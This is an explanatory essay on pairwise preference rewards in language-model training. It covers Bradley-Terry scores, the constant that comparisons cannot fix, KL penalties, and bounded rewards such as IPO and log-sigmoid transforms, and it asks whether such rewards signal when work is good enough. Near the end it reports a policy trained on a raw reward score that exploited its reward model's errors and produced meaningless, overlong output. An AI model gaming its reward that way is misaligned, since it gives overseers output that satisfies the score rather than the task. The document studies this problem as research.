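# Pairwise preference rewards and the missing signal that work is good enough

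## Reward by comparison and the claim that it has no stopping point

Pairwise preference reward is a way of training AI systems in which an output's reward depends on whether a judge prefers it to another output. Developers use it mostly for work that has no answer key, such as essays, summaries, advice, designs and reports. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and usually picks the better of two outputs without rating either one. Comparing is easier than grading, but a preference for one report over another doesn't show whether either is good enough to deliver. One might infer that a system trained on such judgments never learns when its work is good enough, and so has no reason to regard any task as finished. This inference combines several claims, some better supported than others.

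### How reward trains a model

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, computing a probability for each possible next piece. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, adjusts those probabilities. The model writes some outputs, and a person, a program or another model gives each one a number, called the reward. The training procedure uses only this number, without the reasons behind it, to change the model slightly so that outputs like the high-reward ones become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. A model trained this way is called a policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs.

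Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. The reward is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. After much trial and error, it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm. The designer can write this reward in one line because only the temperature matters, and a thermometer measures it. Some language model tasks are similar, since a program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a sum is correct.

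No instrument measures how good a market memo is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the same point about a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer can write a formula that roughly describes success, but the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what people wanted. The paper proposed learning the reward from human judgments and training the policy on it. For language models this became a three-step method, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers first teach a model to answer questions by having it imitate examples. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model whose scores serve as reward. Finally, they train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward usually comes once per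 answer, after the answer is complete.

### Why judges compare

A judge can score one output on its own (a pointwise score) or choose between two outputs for the same prompt (a pairwise preference). Lambert gives an example of each in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book. In the first, an annotator rates the sentence "Paris is the capital of France, known for the Eiffel Tower" 4 out of 5. In the second, the annotator picks a fuller answer over a bare "Paris". One could ask whether a 4 is good enough, but the pick doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, because the annotator could also have picked the better of two poor answers.

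The case for pairwise comparisons is mostly practical. Christiano and colleagues showed people two video clips of a simulated agent, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had a good reward formula. The researchers found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores "in some domains", and just as useful for learning. Raters could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, but they had no way to say that both clips were bad.

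The difficulty of absolute scores is, if anything, plainer with text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, observes that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or more concise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that comparisons also fit directly into existing models of how people choose, and that the usual training objective then needs no absolute labels. The same textbook warns that raters can still misjudge, favouring an answer because it is long or because it sounds confident even when it is wrong.

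According to Lambert's lecture, almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as supplementary data, but the pairwise format is "a convention, not a law". Alternatives include a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output and a written critique. Developers don't use richer signals much, and these are harder to collect.

### Where comparison enters

Comparison can enter at three points in the life of a model.

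- **Fitting a reward model.** Judges compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a Bradley-Terry score to each output, a number chosen so that the difference between two scores predicts which output a judge will prefer. This objective constrains only the differences between scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out.
- **Ranking outputs during training.** A judge compares the policy's fresh outputs with one another, and the results become the reward directly. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), an AI judge sees each pair twice, in both orders, and has to pick a winner each time, so that a tie arises only when its two picks conflict.
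- **Choosing among outputs after training.** The system produces several outputs and keeps the one that a judge or reward model likes best, a method known as best-of-n. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, sampled four submissions per task and had GPT-5 pick the best.

A system can use comparisons at one of these points and not at the others. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on rewards for image generation, uses pairwise preferences to help train the reward model but pointwise scores to train the policy. Comparing every output with every other is expensive, and if developers make only a few comparisons to save money, an output's reward depends on which others it happened to be compared with.

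### A memo in three drafts

Suppose an AI agent has to write a two-page market memo for a client. It produces three drafts, A, B and C, and a reward model gives them Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. These scores are forecasts of a judge's preferences, not marks for quality. A one-point gap means the judge is expected to prefer the higher-scoring draft about 73% of the time, and a two-point gap means about 88%.

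The client has an acceptance bar, a level of quality at which she would take the memo and pay for it, but nobody has told the judge where it is. She may want only a quick, rough picture of the market, in which case C would do, or she may be sending the memo to her investors and would reject even A. The judge has only been asked which draft is better, so it ranks A above B and B above C in either case.

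### The claim in three parts

The claim is that an AI system rewarded by comparison has no stopping point. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Comparisons do not reveal the acceptance bar.
2. The reward therefore pays for improvement at every level of quality, above the bar as well as below it.
3. An agent trained on that reward therefore has no point at which it is finished.

The first step of the three-part claim closely matches a point made by Rho and Lee (2025) in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. They write that pairwise data capture "relative preference, not response acceptability", and that a reward model trained on such data can rank responses without being able to tell whether any of them is acceptable. They are concerned about work that is too poor, since best-of-n may return the least bad candidate when all of them are bad. Under the three-part claim, the same missing signal causes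 the opposite problem, in which an agent keeps polishing a memo that the client would have accepted hours ago.

Each step of the argument needs a different kind of support. Mathematics can settle whether comparisons reveal the threshold for good enough work, once it is clear what the judges were asked. Whether further improvement keeps increasing the reward depends on how developers turn comparisons into reward, including which rival an output has to beat and whether a wide win is rewarded more than a narrow one. Whether an agent ever considers itself finished depends on further premises about what an agent adopts from the reward used to train it, and on evidence of what trained agents do. Someone could therefore accept the mathematics and still reject the conclusion about agents.

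### Bar, ceiling and price

"No stopping point" is also vague because it could mean that the reward lacks any of at least three things. The first is a bar, the level where acceptable work begins. The second is a ceiling, a level beyond which improvement earns nothing more. The third is a penalty for further work, such as a deduction for hours, words or computing time. The thermostat's reward has a bar, since a policy earns nothing when the room is three degrees off target. It also has a ceiling, since a policy earns no more when the room is exactly on target than when it is one degree off. It has no penalty for further work, because a policy that burned twice the gas to hold the same temperature would earn just as much.

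Work can lose a comparison and still be good enough to use. In GDPval, experts from 44 occupations compared AI deliverables with a human professional's work without being told which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues then asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the human's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the expert preferred GPT-5's version, so the losses themselves were not clear-cut. Yet the paper's estimate of how much time AI could save treats every loss as work below the expert's quality bar. Its formula has the expert redo the task whenever the model loses, which is 61% of the time for GPT-5, given its win rate of 39%.

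An agent can also win comparisons without producing acceptable work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects and had evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept each deliverable. Evaluators also compared the agents' deliverables with each other to give each agent an Elo rating, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The ratings put the agents in a clear order, from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, with human professionals fixed at 1,000. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones, but the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects.

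Whether the reward has a ceiling is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on the choice of rival. Patwardhan and colleagues list as an advantage of GDPval that a win rate has no "upper limit", because once models beat the human experts, evaluators can replace the experts with stronger models and keep measuring. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, keeps the rival fixed. An AI judge compares each deliverable with an expert's and scores a win or a tie as 1 and a loss as 0. This is still a pairwise comparison, but its bar and its ceiling are both at the level of the expert's work, since a decisive win counts for no more than a tie. Both are methods of measurement rather than training rewards, though a developer could train on either.

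Lambert describes the KL penalty, which developers commonly add to the reward. It grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started from, but it doesn't penalize working longer. Reinforcement learning also has a standard method, discounting, that makes late rewards worth less than early ones. Implementations for language models usually turn it off, so it doesn't lower an answer's reward for taking longer to write.

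The memo shows how the three properties combine. Suppose B meets the client's standard but C does not, and that C takes the agent one hour, B two hours and A three. The rewards below are made up for illustration.

| Reward | Draft C | Draft B | Draft A | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 0 | 1 | 2 | none |
| 5 for an acceptable draft, plus the score | 0 | 6 | 7 | bar |
| The score, minus 1.5 per hour | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 | price |
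| 1 for an acceptable draft | 0 | 1 | 1 | bar, ceiling |
| 1 for an acceptable draft, minus 0.1 per hour | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | bar, ceiling, price |

A bar alone does not favour stopping, since A still earns more than B. An hourly penalty alone does favour stopping, but the stopping point doesn't depend on what the client wants. At 1.5 per hour the agent does best to hand over C, which she will reject, and at 0.5 per hour it does best to go on to A. With a bar and a ceiling but no penalty, the third hour doesn't change the reward, so the agent has no reason to stop at B and none to continue. The last reward in the table is the only one under which B, the first draft the client would accept, earns more than the others.

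## What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a judge's choices into scores, is short, and it shows which facts about the outputs those choices can fix.

### From choices to scores

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the model's prediction is:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives each draft a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of −1 gives the weaker draft a 26.9% chance.

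The Bradley-Terry model is named after R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, whose 1952 *Biometrika* article is cited in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Bradley Terry model*. In *Paired Comparisons*, a survey of the wider field, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable applications. People in these fields often want only a ranking. There are also theoretical reasons to choose the model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) proposes a measure of simplicity for models of pairwise comparison and shows that Bradley-Terry scores highest on it under plausible constraints.

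Each judgment consists of a prompt x, a chosen output and a rejected one. Developers adjust the reward model to make the average of the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives memo drafts A and B scores of 2 and 1. The loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B, in which case the next adjustment narrows the gap between the scores. Over many judgments, the gap settles where the predicted share of wins for A matches the share that judges gave it, as far as the reward model's flexibility allows.

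The same formula applies to longer rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, uses labelers' rankings of four to nine answers to each prompt. It splits each ranking into all its pairs, so nine answers produce 36 comparisons, and each comparison enters the loss as a gap between two scores.

### A constant that no comparison can detect

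Let c(x) be any number that may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for every output to a given prompt. Add it to all the scores for that prompt. The gap between A and B becomes

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

which is the gap they had before. The predicted probability therefore stays the same. The loss depends on the scores only through such gaps, so it stays the same too, on any set of same-prompt comparisons, however large.

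Memo drafts A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, so the predicted probability that A beats B is σ(1) = 0.731, and that A beats C is σ(2) = 0.881. Subtracting 5 from each score gives −3, −4 and −5, but the gaps are still 1 and 2, so the predictions don't change. Someone who treated the scores as grades might pass the drafts before the subtraction and fail them all after it.

Developers often build a reward model from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. If that layer includes a constant term, the term cancels out of every comparison, so training on the pairwise loss never changes it. The term keeps its initial value unless a developer changes it by some other means.

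Collecting more comparisons doesn't reveal the constant that can be added to every score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that, under certain regularity conditions, a neural reward model fitted to enough comparisons converges to the true reward "up to an additive constant". *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the strength of people's preferences, gives the classical result for a fixed list of items. If a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, comparisons determine the best-fitting scores except for one shared constant. Statisticians set this constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to sum to zero, which would turn the memo's scores into 1, 0 and −1.

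Pairwise comparisons lack more than a correctly placed zero. They also leave out the client's acceptance bar, which she could move without changing her mind about any pair of drafts. Suppose the client who wants only a rough picture and the client who is writing to her investors are two people with identical tastes. The first would accept all three drafts and the second would accept none. If each client labels pairs of drafts, the developer can receive the same choices from both. Any method that uses only these choices must give both clients the same answer about which drafts are acceptable, and that answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

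The example of the two clients doesn't depend on the logistic function. Sun and colleagues also derive a model in which judges' errors follow a bell curve, and the probability of a win still depends only on the gap. A more unusual curve would also leave the two files identical.

Developers usually use a reward model to pick the best output, and none of this matters much for that job. Sun and colleagues point out that it requires only the right order, so any transformation of the scores that preserves the order will do. A developer can choose the best of three memos without the missing constant. But to decide whether to commission a fourth, the developer needs to know whether the best one is good enough, and the order doesn't show that.

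### The constant under a KL penalty

Under the standard objective, the overall level of the scores doesn't affect the policy they are used to train. Subtracting 5 from every score turns a reward of 2, which looks like encouragement, into a reward of −3, which looks like punishment, but training still produces the same policy.

That objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where the number β sets how costly it is to move. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the policy that maximizes this objective:

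π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy produces output y given prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible outputs y. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding c(x) to every score multiplies the numerator by exp(c(x)/β). It multiplies every term in the sum Z(x), and therefore Z(x) itself, by the same factor. The two factors cancel, so the policy does not change.

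For example, suppose the starting model can write only drafts A, B and C, each with probability one third, and that β is 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the drafts weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing these by their total gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Scores of −3, −4 and −5 give much smaller weights of 0.0498, 0.0183 and 0.0067, but in the same proportions, so the probabilities do not change.

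The constant c(x) raises every policy's average reward by the same amount, so it can't make one policy better than another. This assumes that the policy receives the constant exactly once per prompt, whatever it writes. The constant can affect behaviour when an agent may decline a task or collect reward repeatedly.

The example also shows that training with a KL penalty converges to a policy that still gives some probability to responses other than A. That policy depends on β, the starting model and the gaps between scores. Halving β to 0.5, for example, raises the probability of A to 86.7%. The calculation doesn't include the client's standard for acceptable work, so a client who would accept anything and one who would accept nothing end up with the same policy.

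### Ties and strengths of preference

If forced choices don't show whether work is good enough, judges may need more options. Lambert's lecture shows a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a midpoint for outputs that are about the same. Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model allow such ties. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), which ranks arguments by quality, refers to one that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967.

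Rao and Kupper's version adds a margin, d, which measures how large a difference must be before judges notice it or care about it. A beats B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B) − d), B beats A with probability σ(r(B) − r(A) − d), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With a margin of 0.5, draft A beats B 62% of the time, B beats A 18% of the time, and they tie about 20% of the time. The formula still uses only the gap between the two scores, so c(x) cancels as before.

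A tie between two drafts shows only that they are close in quality. Both may be polished memos with different strengths, or both may get the size of the market wrong. A client who called every pair a tie could be happy with all the drafts or with none of them.

Strengths of preference also leave open how good either draft is. When a judge calls A "much better" than B, she gives information about the size of the gap, which can help a reward model learn from fewer comparisons. *ResponseRank* uses this kind of information but still treats utilities in preference training as known only up to a shift. According to Lambert, developers usually reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before they fit the model.

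### Comparisons across prompts

Judges nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt. You can therefore add a different constant to the reward model's scores for each prompt without changing how well it fits those comparisons. If a memo scores 3 and a software patch scores 1, no judgment in the data supports ranking the memo higher.

Sun and colleagues argue that restricting comparisons to a single prompt has no theoretical basis, and they propose having judges compare answers to different prompts to make the labels more accurate. Two answers to one prompt from one model are often close in quality, and judges make more mistakes on close pairs. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In a worked example with normally distributed quality, judges label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and 84.3% if the variance in quality is ten times larger.

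Comparisons between outputs for different prompts also restrict the constants that can be added to each prompt's scores. Suppose a judge compares the memo with the patch. Adding c(memo) to the memo's score and c(patch) to the patch's score changes the gap by c(memo) − c(patch), so the prediction stays the same only if the two constants are equal. If a chain of comparisons links all thousand prompts, all thousand constants must be equal. Their shared value is still undetermined, because adding it to every score changes no gap. If the comparisons don't link all the prompts, more than one constant is undetermined. *ResponseRank* warns that scores can be compared only between kinds of output that the training comparisons connect.

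How useful the links are depends on what judges think they are comparing. If they compare only quality, the common scale can't reflect that one client needs less than another. If they compare how well each output serves the person who asked for it, draft B would do better as a quick briefing than as a document for investors, and the choices would carry information about how the bar differs from task to task. A handful of accept-or-reject decisions on some of the tasks could then help to locate the bar on all of them. Without any such decisions, though, the judge's choice would look the same whether both clients were satisfied or both were disappointed, one less so than the other.

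### Setting the zero by hand

Developers do choose a zero point for the reward. The InstructGPT researchers note that their loss is "invariant to shifts in reward", so they added a constant that gave the labelers' demonstration answers an average score of 0. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had done much the same two years earlier in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and shifted the reward so that the posters' own summaries averaged 0. This seems to supply the missing standard, since a positive score would mean the work is better than a person's and a negative score would mean it is worse.

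The memo shows that the choice of zero changes little. All four rows of the table below predict the same choices and lead to the same trained policy.

| Where the zero comes from | A | B | C | Meaning of a zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original scale | 2 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Scores sum to zero | 1 | 0 | −1 | average for these drafts |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.69 | −0.31 | −1.31 | as likely after training as before |
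| A human's memo, originally at 3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | level with the human's memo |

Rafailov and colleagues built Direct Preference Optimization on the cancellation. It trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and uses β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) as the score. The table uses the three equally likely drafts and the β of 1 from before. Draft B has a negative score there because training made it less likely, but the score doesn't show whether a client would accept it.

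Setting zero at the average score of human-written answers across many prompts gives it more meaning, but less than it seems. On any single prompt, the human's answer may score well above or below zero. A human-written answer may also be unacceptable. When Stiennon and colleagues tested news articles, their labelers preferred copies of the articles' first three sentences to the human-written reference summaries.

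Reaching a reward of zero doesn't stop training, because the objective rewards a move from 0 to 1 just as it rewards a move from −1 to 0. The results on the Reddit posts are what we would expect from such an objective. Labelers preferred the summaries of the trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human ones 61% of the time. For the model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries. These percentages come from people rather than the reward model, so they are good evidence that the policies passed the human level.

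Rafailov and colleagues explain that rewards are normalized to reduce their variance. A developer who wanted to stop at the human level would have to add a rule, for instance that scores above zero earn no additional reward. She would also need to know that the human's work was acceptable. If the client has already accepted last year's memo, a better draft is presumably good enough too, because the client's earlier decision set a standard that the comparison can apply to the new draft. But a draft that is worse than last year's memo may also be good enough, so the comparison can't establish that a draft is unacceptable.

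### Whether a judge's own standard leaves a trace

A natural objection is that judges bring their own standards to comparisons. An experienced editor who picks the better of two memos usually has a view about whether she would send either out, and it would be odd if that view had no effect on thousands of her choices.

An editor's standard for good enough work does not affect her pairwise labels if she applies it equally to both drafts. Sun and colleagues describe a judge as someone who adds a personal bias to the true value of each output and picks the higher total. If a severe editor takes three points off every draft and an indulgent one adds two, these adjustments cancel in each comparison, and the two editors make the same choices. The result is the same if an editor scores each draft by how far it exceeds her standard, because she subtracts the same amount from both.

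Stiennon and colleagues' labelers had standards for what counted as a good summary. Asked to rate summaries from 1 to 7, they gave a 7 to 23% of the human-written summaries and 45% of the larger model's. Pairwise comparisons would not have recorded either figure. The InstructGPT team also asked labelers to rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and to mark whether an answer failed to follow the instruction or was unsuitable for a customer assistant. These judgments are close to deciding whether an answer is acceptable. The researchers used them to evaluate the models, but the reward model's loss had no term for them.

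A standard can leave a trace in the fitted scores if it changes how the judge compares. Suppose a client cares only whether a memo is usable, and A and B are usable but C is not. She chooses between A and B at random and almost always prefers either one to C. The fitted scores then put A and B together and C far below, with her bar somewhere in between. If there were hundreds of drafts of gradually rising quality, a sudden jump in the scores would be a noticeable clue to where the bar is. An editor who considers style only once the facts are right would be a milder case.

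Pairwise labels can therefore contain a hint of the bar. But to read the step as a bar, the developer has to assume that this client is indifferent between usable memos. Another client might produce the same labels because A and B are equally good and C, though much weaker, is still usable. And if the indifferent client found all three drafts usable, she would toss a coin every time, just as she would if she found none of them usable. The developer could tell these cases apart by letting the client reject both drafts.

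## How much each reward pays for a further improvement

A developer who doesn't know how good the client needs the work to be can still choose a reward that almost stops growing as scores rise, because the developer writes the formula that turns scores into reward, and that formula sets the maximum.

If the developer rewards each draft by how often it beats last year's memo, the reward levels off once a draft beats that memo nearly every time. It levels off at the same point for the two clients with identical tastes and different standards, so it doesn't reflect either client's standard for an acceptable draft. The earlier reward, which adds a bonus of 5 to the score of an acceptable draft, does reflect the client's standard but has no ceiling.

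### One more point of score

The table shows how much each reward increases when an output's Bradley-Terry score rises by one point, starting from 0, 2 or 4 points above a reference output's score.

| Reward | 0 above | 2 above | 4 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Win rate against a fixed reference | 0.231 | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| Win rate against rivals that improve equally | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
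| Logarithm of the chance of beating a fixed reference | 0.380 | 0.078 | 0.011 |
| A hard pass mark, already met with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are comparable along a row but not down a column, since a developer can multiply any reward by a constant.

The first row is constant by definition. In the second row, an output that scores the same as the reference wins half the time, and one more point raises that to 73.1%. An output 4 points ahead already wins 98.2% of the time. One more point raises that to 99.3%, and no improvement can add more than 1.8 percentage points.

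In the third row, the rivals have caught up before each improvement, so the output always starts from a 50% win rate and gains 0.231 from one more point. The fourth row uses the natural logarithm of the win probability. It flattens above the reference much as the win rate does, but below the reference, one more point for an output 4 points behind adds 0.970 to the logarithm and only 0.029 to the win rate.

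A hard pass mark gives all acceptable work the same reward, so improving an output that is already sure to pass gains nothing more. But if the judge sometimes fails good work by mistake, a better draft may pass more often and so get a slightly higher reward on average.

A win rate against a fixed reference therefore works like a soft pass mark, even though it is built from pairwise judgments. The mark is very soft, because an output's score has to rise by about 4.4 points to take it from winning 10% of the time to winning 90%. The open-ended rewards are the raw score and the win rate against rivals that keep improving.

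Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, treat rewards like those in the first four rows as one family, in which each reward is the average of an increasing function of the win probability against a chosen rival. They prove that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, all members with a fixed rival have the same best policy, which also has the highest possible win rate against every other rival. Draft A therefore still scores higher than draft B under a reward that flattens, but its lead is so small that a small penalty can outweigh it.

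Suppose each further point of score carries a penalty of 0.05 in reward. With a fixed reference, going from 2 points above it to 3 adds 0.072, which is more than the penalty, but going from 3 to 4 adds only 0.029. The agent therefore does best to stop at 3. With the raw score or an equally improving rival, the penalty never exceeds the gain.

This assumes that every point takes the same amount of work, but the first point may take an hour and the fifth a week. If a fixed amount were then subtracted from the reward for each hour of work, further improvement would stop being worthwhile at some level, even under the raw score.

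### Fixed and moving opponents

Suppose drafts A and B score 2 and 1, and each is compared with an old memo that scores −3. A wins 99.3% of the time and B wins 98.2%, so A's reward is only slightly higher. If the opponent instead scores 2, the same as A, then A wins 50% of the time and B wins 26.9%. The drafts and the judge's preferences haven't changed, but the extra reward for writing A rather than B is about twenty times larger.

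The fixed opponent is often the model as it was before training. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the reward in identity preference optimization (IPO) as an output's average chance of beating a fresh output from that model. As the policy improves, it wins more of these comparisons and has less reward left to gain.

The opponent can also train. Zhang and Ranganath describe games in which two models each try to raise their win rate against the other. One example they give is Nash Learning from Human Feedback, where any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. In practice, training against a fixed opponent can differ little from training against a moving one. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), an online version of IPO, which collects new comparisons during training, is equivalent to one of the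 algorithms for the Nash Learning game. Ranking a policy's outputs within a group also makes the policy its own moving opponent.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the model that supplies the opponents from the model that the KL penalty pulls the policy towards. A developer can update the first and freeze the second. The policy can then always gain reward by beating its latest opponents, but the penalty grows as the policy moves away from where it began. This can limit how much the policy changes, even though the incentive to improve is open-ended.

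### When one output always wins

The raw score can overwhelm that penalty. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, studied the following objective, where Ψ is any function that never decreases and y′ is an output from the opponent:

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β × KL divergence from the starting model

If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first term is the average score gap between the policy's outputs and the opponent's. This gap is the policy's average raw score minus a constant, so using it leads to the same policy as using the raw score. The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 98.2% to 99.3% increases the reward as much as raising it from 50% to 73.1%, which Azar and colleagues suggest "may be undesirable".

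Suppose judges always prefer A to B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 1 only if the gap between the scores is infinite. The best policy weights each output by exp(score/β), where a higher β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. An infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite, so the policy gives B zero probability however high the developer sets β.

This can happen even when judges disagree. If they would prefer A 80% of the time and the developer collects only three comparisons, A has a 51% chance of winning all three. The best fit to those data is again an infinite gap.

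IPO, which Azar and colleagues propose as the remedy, sets Ψ(q) = q, so the reward is the win probability and can't exceed 1. In their example, the starting model writes A and B equally often, and each answer is compared with one from that model. A always beats B and ties with itself, so its average win probability is 3/4, and B's is 1/4. The best policy then writes A with probability σ(0.5/β). That is 51% when β is 10, 62% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 0.1, so β again controls how strongly the policy favors A.

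The bound also limits how far any policy can move before the KL penalty outweighs the gain, whereas the raw score sets no such limit. The win rate can't rise by more than 1, so the penalty always exceeds the gain when the KL divergence is greater than 1/β.

The paper's evidence for IPO comes from toy problems with three or four options and no language model. In one problem, the data compared each pair of three options once, and one option won both of its comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization put all its probability on that option for every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the starting policy when β was large.

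Azar and colleagues think that training with a separate reward model may be more robust in practice, because real reward models don't fit the data perfectly and so the gaps between their rewards never become infinite. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) agrees with them that an unbounded reward can dominate the KL term. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues against IPO that its training loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two compared outputs, not how far each probability has moved from its starting value. If the data compare only outputs A and B, the policy could keep the right ratio between them while both become rare and a third output, C, becomes common.

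### Defining good as better than a reference

IPO arrives at a ceiling by way of the KL penalty. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what it means for an output to be good. They call an output good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference output for the same prompt. Their argument then has three steps:

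1. The aim of training is to make the model write as it did before, but with more weight on outputs that are likely to be good. The new probability of an output should be proportional to its old probability times P(good)^(1/β).
2. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty multiplies each old probability by exp(u/β), up to a constant. The two expressions match if u = log P(good).
3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(good) = σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference output's score. The reward should therefore be u = log σ(r − r_ref).

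This is the fourth row of the table. The unknown constant c(x) cancels in r − r_ref, so it does no harm here.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two outputs that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second output over the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two outputs, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably either.

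To test the method, they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on two collections of human comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each collection to fit a reward model and half to train the policy. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. They varied the KL penalty and judged the results with two models that had not supplied the training reward.

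The transformed reward beat the raw score at every distance from the starting model, according to both judges. Policies trained on it produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores. They also formatted fewer answers as lists and told people to consult a professional less often, two habits that reward models score highly. Neither half of the method worked alone. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve changed nothing, as expected from the mathematics, and applying the curve around a fixed score of 0 made results worse.

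The logarithm also helps when work must meet several standards. Suppose one memo beats the reference 90% of the time on accuracy and 90% on style, and another does so 45% of the time on accuracy and 99% on style. Their raw scores, which are the log-odds of winning, add up to the same total. The transformed rewards add up to more for the first memo, because the second memo's extra style adds too little reward to make up for its errors. If the two judgments are independent, the first memo is about 1.8 times as likely to beat the reference on both standards.

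### Tests of bounded rewards

Later evidence is clearer for limiting the reward than for using the logarithm. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, dropped the logarithm and used σ(r − r_ref) as the reward (the table's second row). They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, for one pass through about 33,000 examples, and compared their reward with the raw score and seven other methods. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, with a correction for length.

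The model trained on the raw score won 0.1% of these comparisons. The model trained on Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid reward won 47.6%, slightly worse than no training at all, and the one trained on the bounded win probability won 70.8%. The raw-score model had learned to exploit errors in its reward model. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it produced a meaningless string of technical words. Its answers were on average more than twice as long as the starting model's, while those of the model trained on the bounded reward were about a third longer.

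Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the effect on the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during this kind of training and learns badly when rewards get very large. The logarithm limits rewards only from above, so an output 10 points below the reference still gets a reward of about −10. This may partly explain why the logarithm did worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The shape of the curve may matter less than limiting the reward. Rescaling scores linearly between the lowest and highest seen so far reached a 67% win rate, although that rate fell during a second pass through the data, while the win rate for the bounded win probability did not.

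The bounded reward's advantage also depends on the model and the training algorithm. When Llama 3.1-8B was trained using an algorithm with a critic, training on the raw score collapsed, while the bounded reward kept the win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B, trained without a critic, did slightly better on the raw score, at about 84% against 81%.

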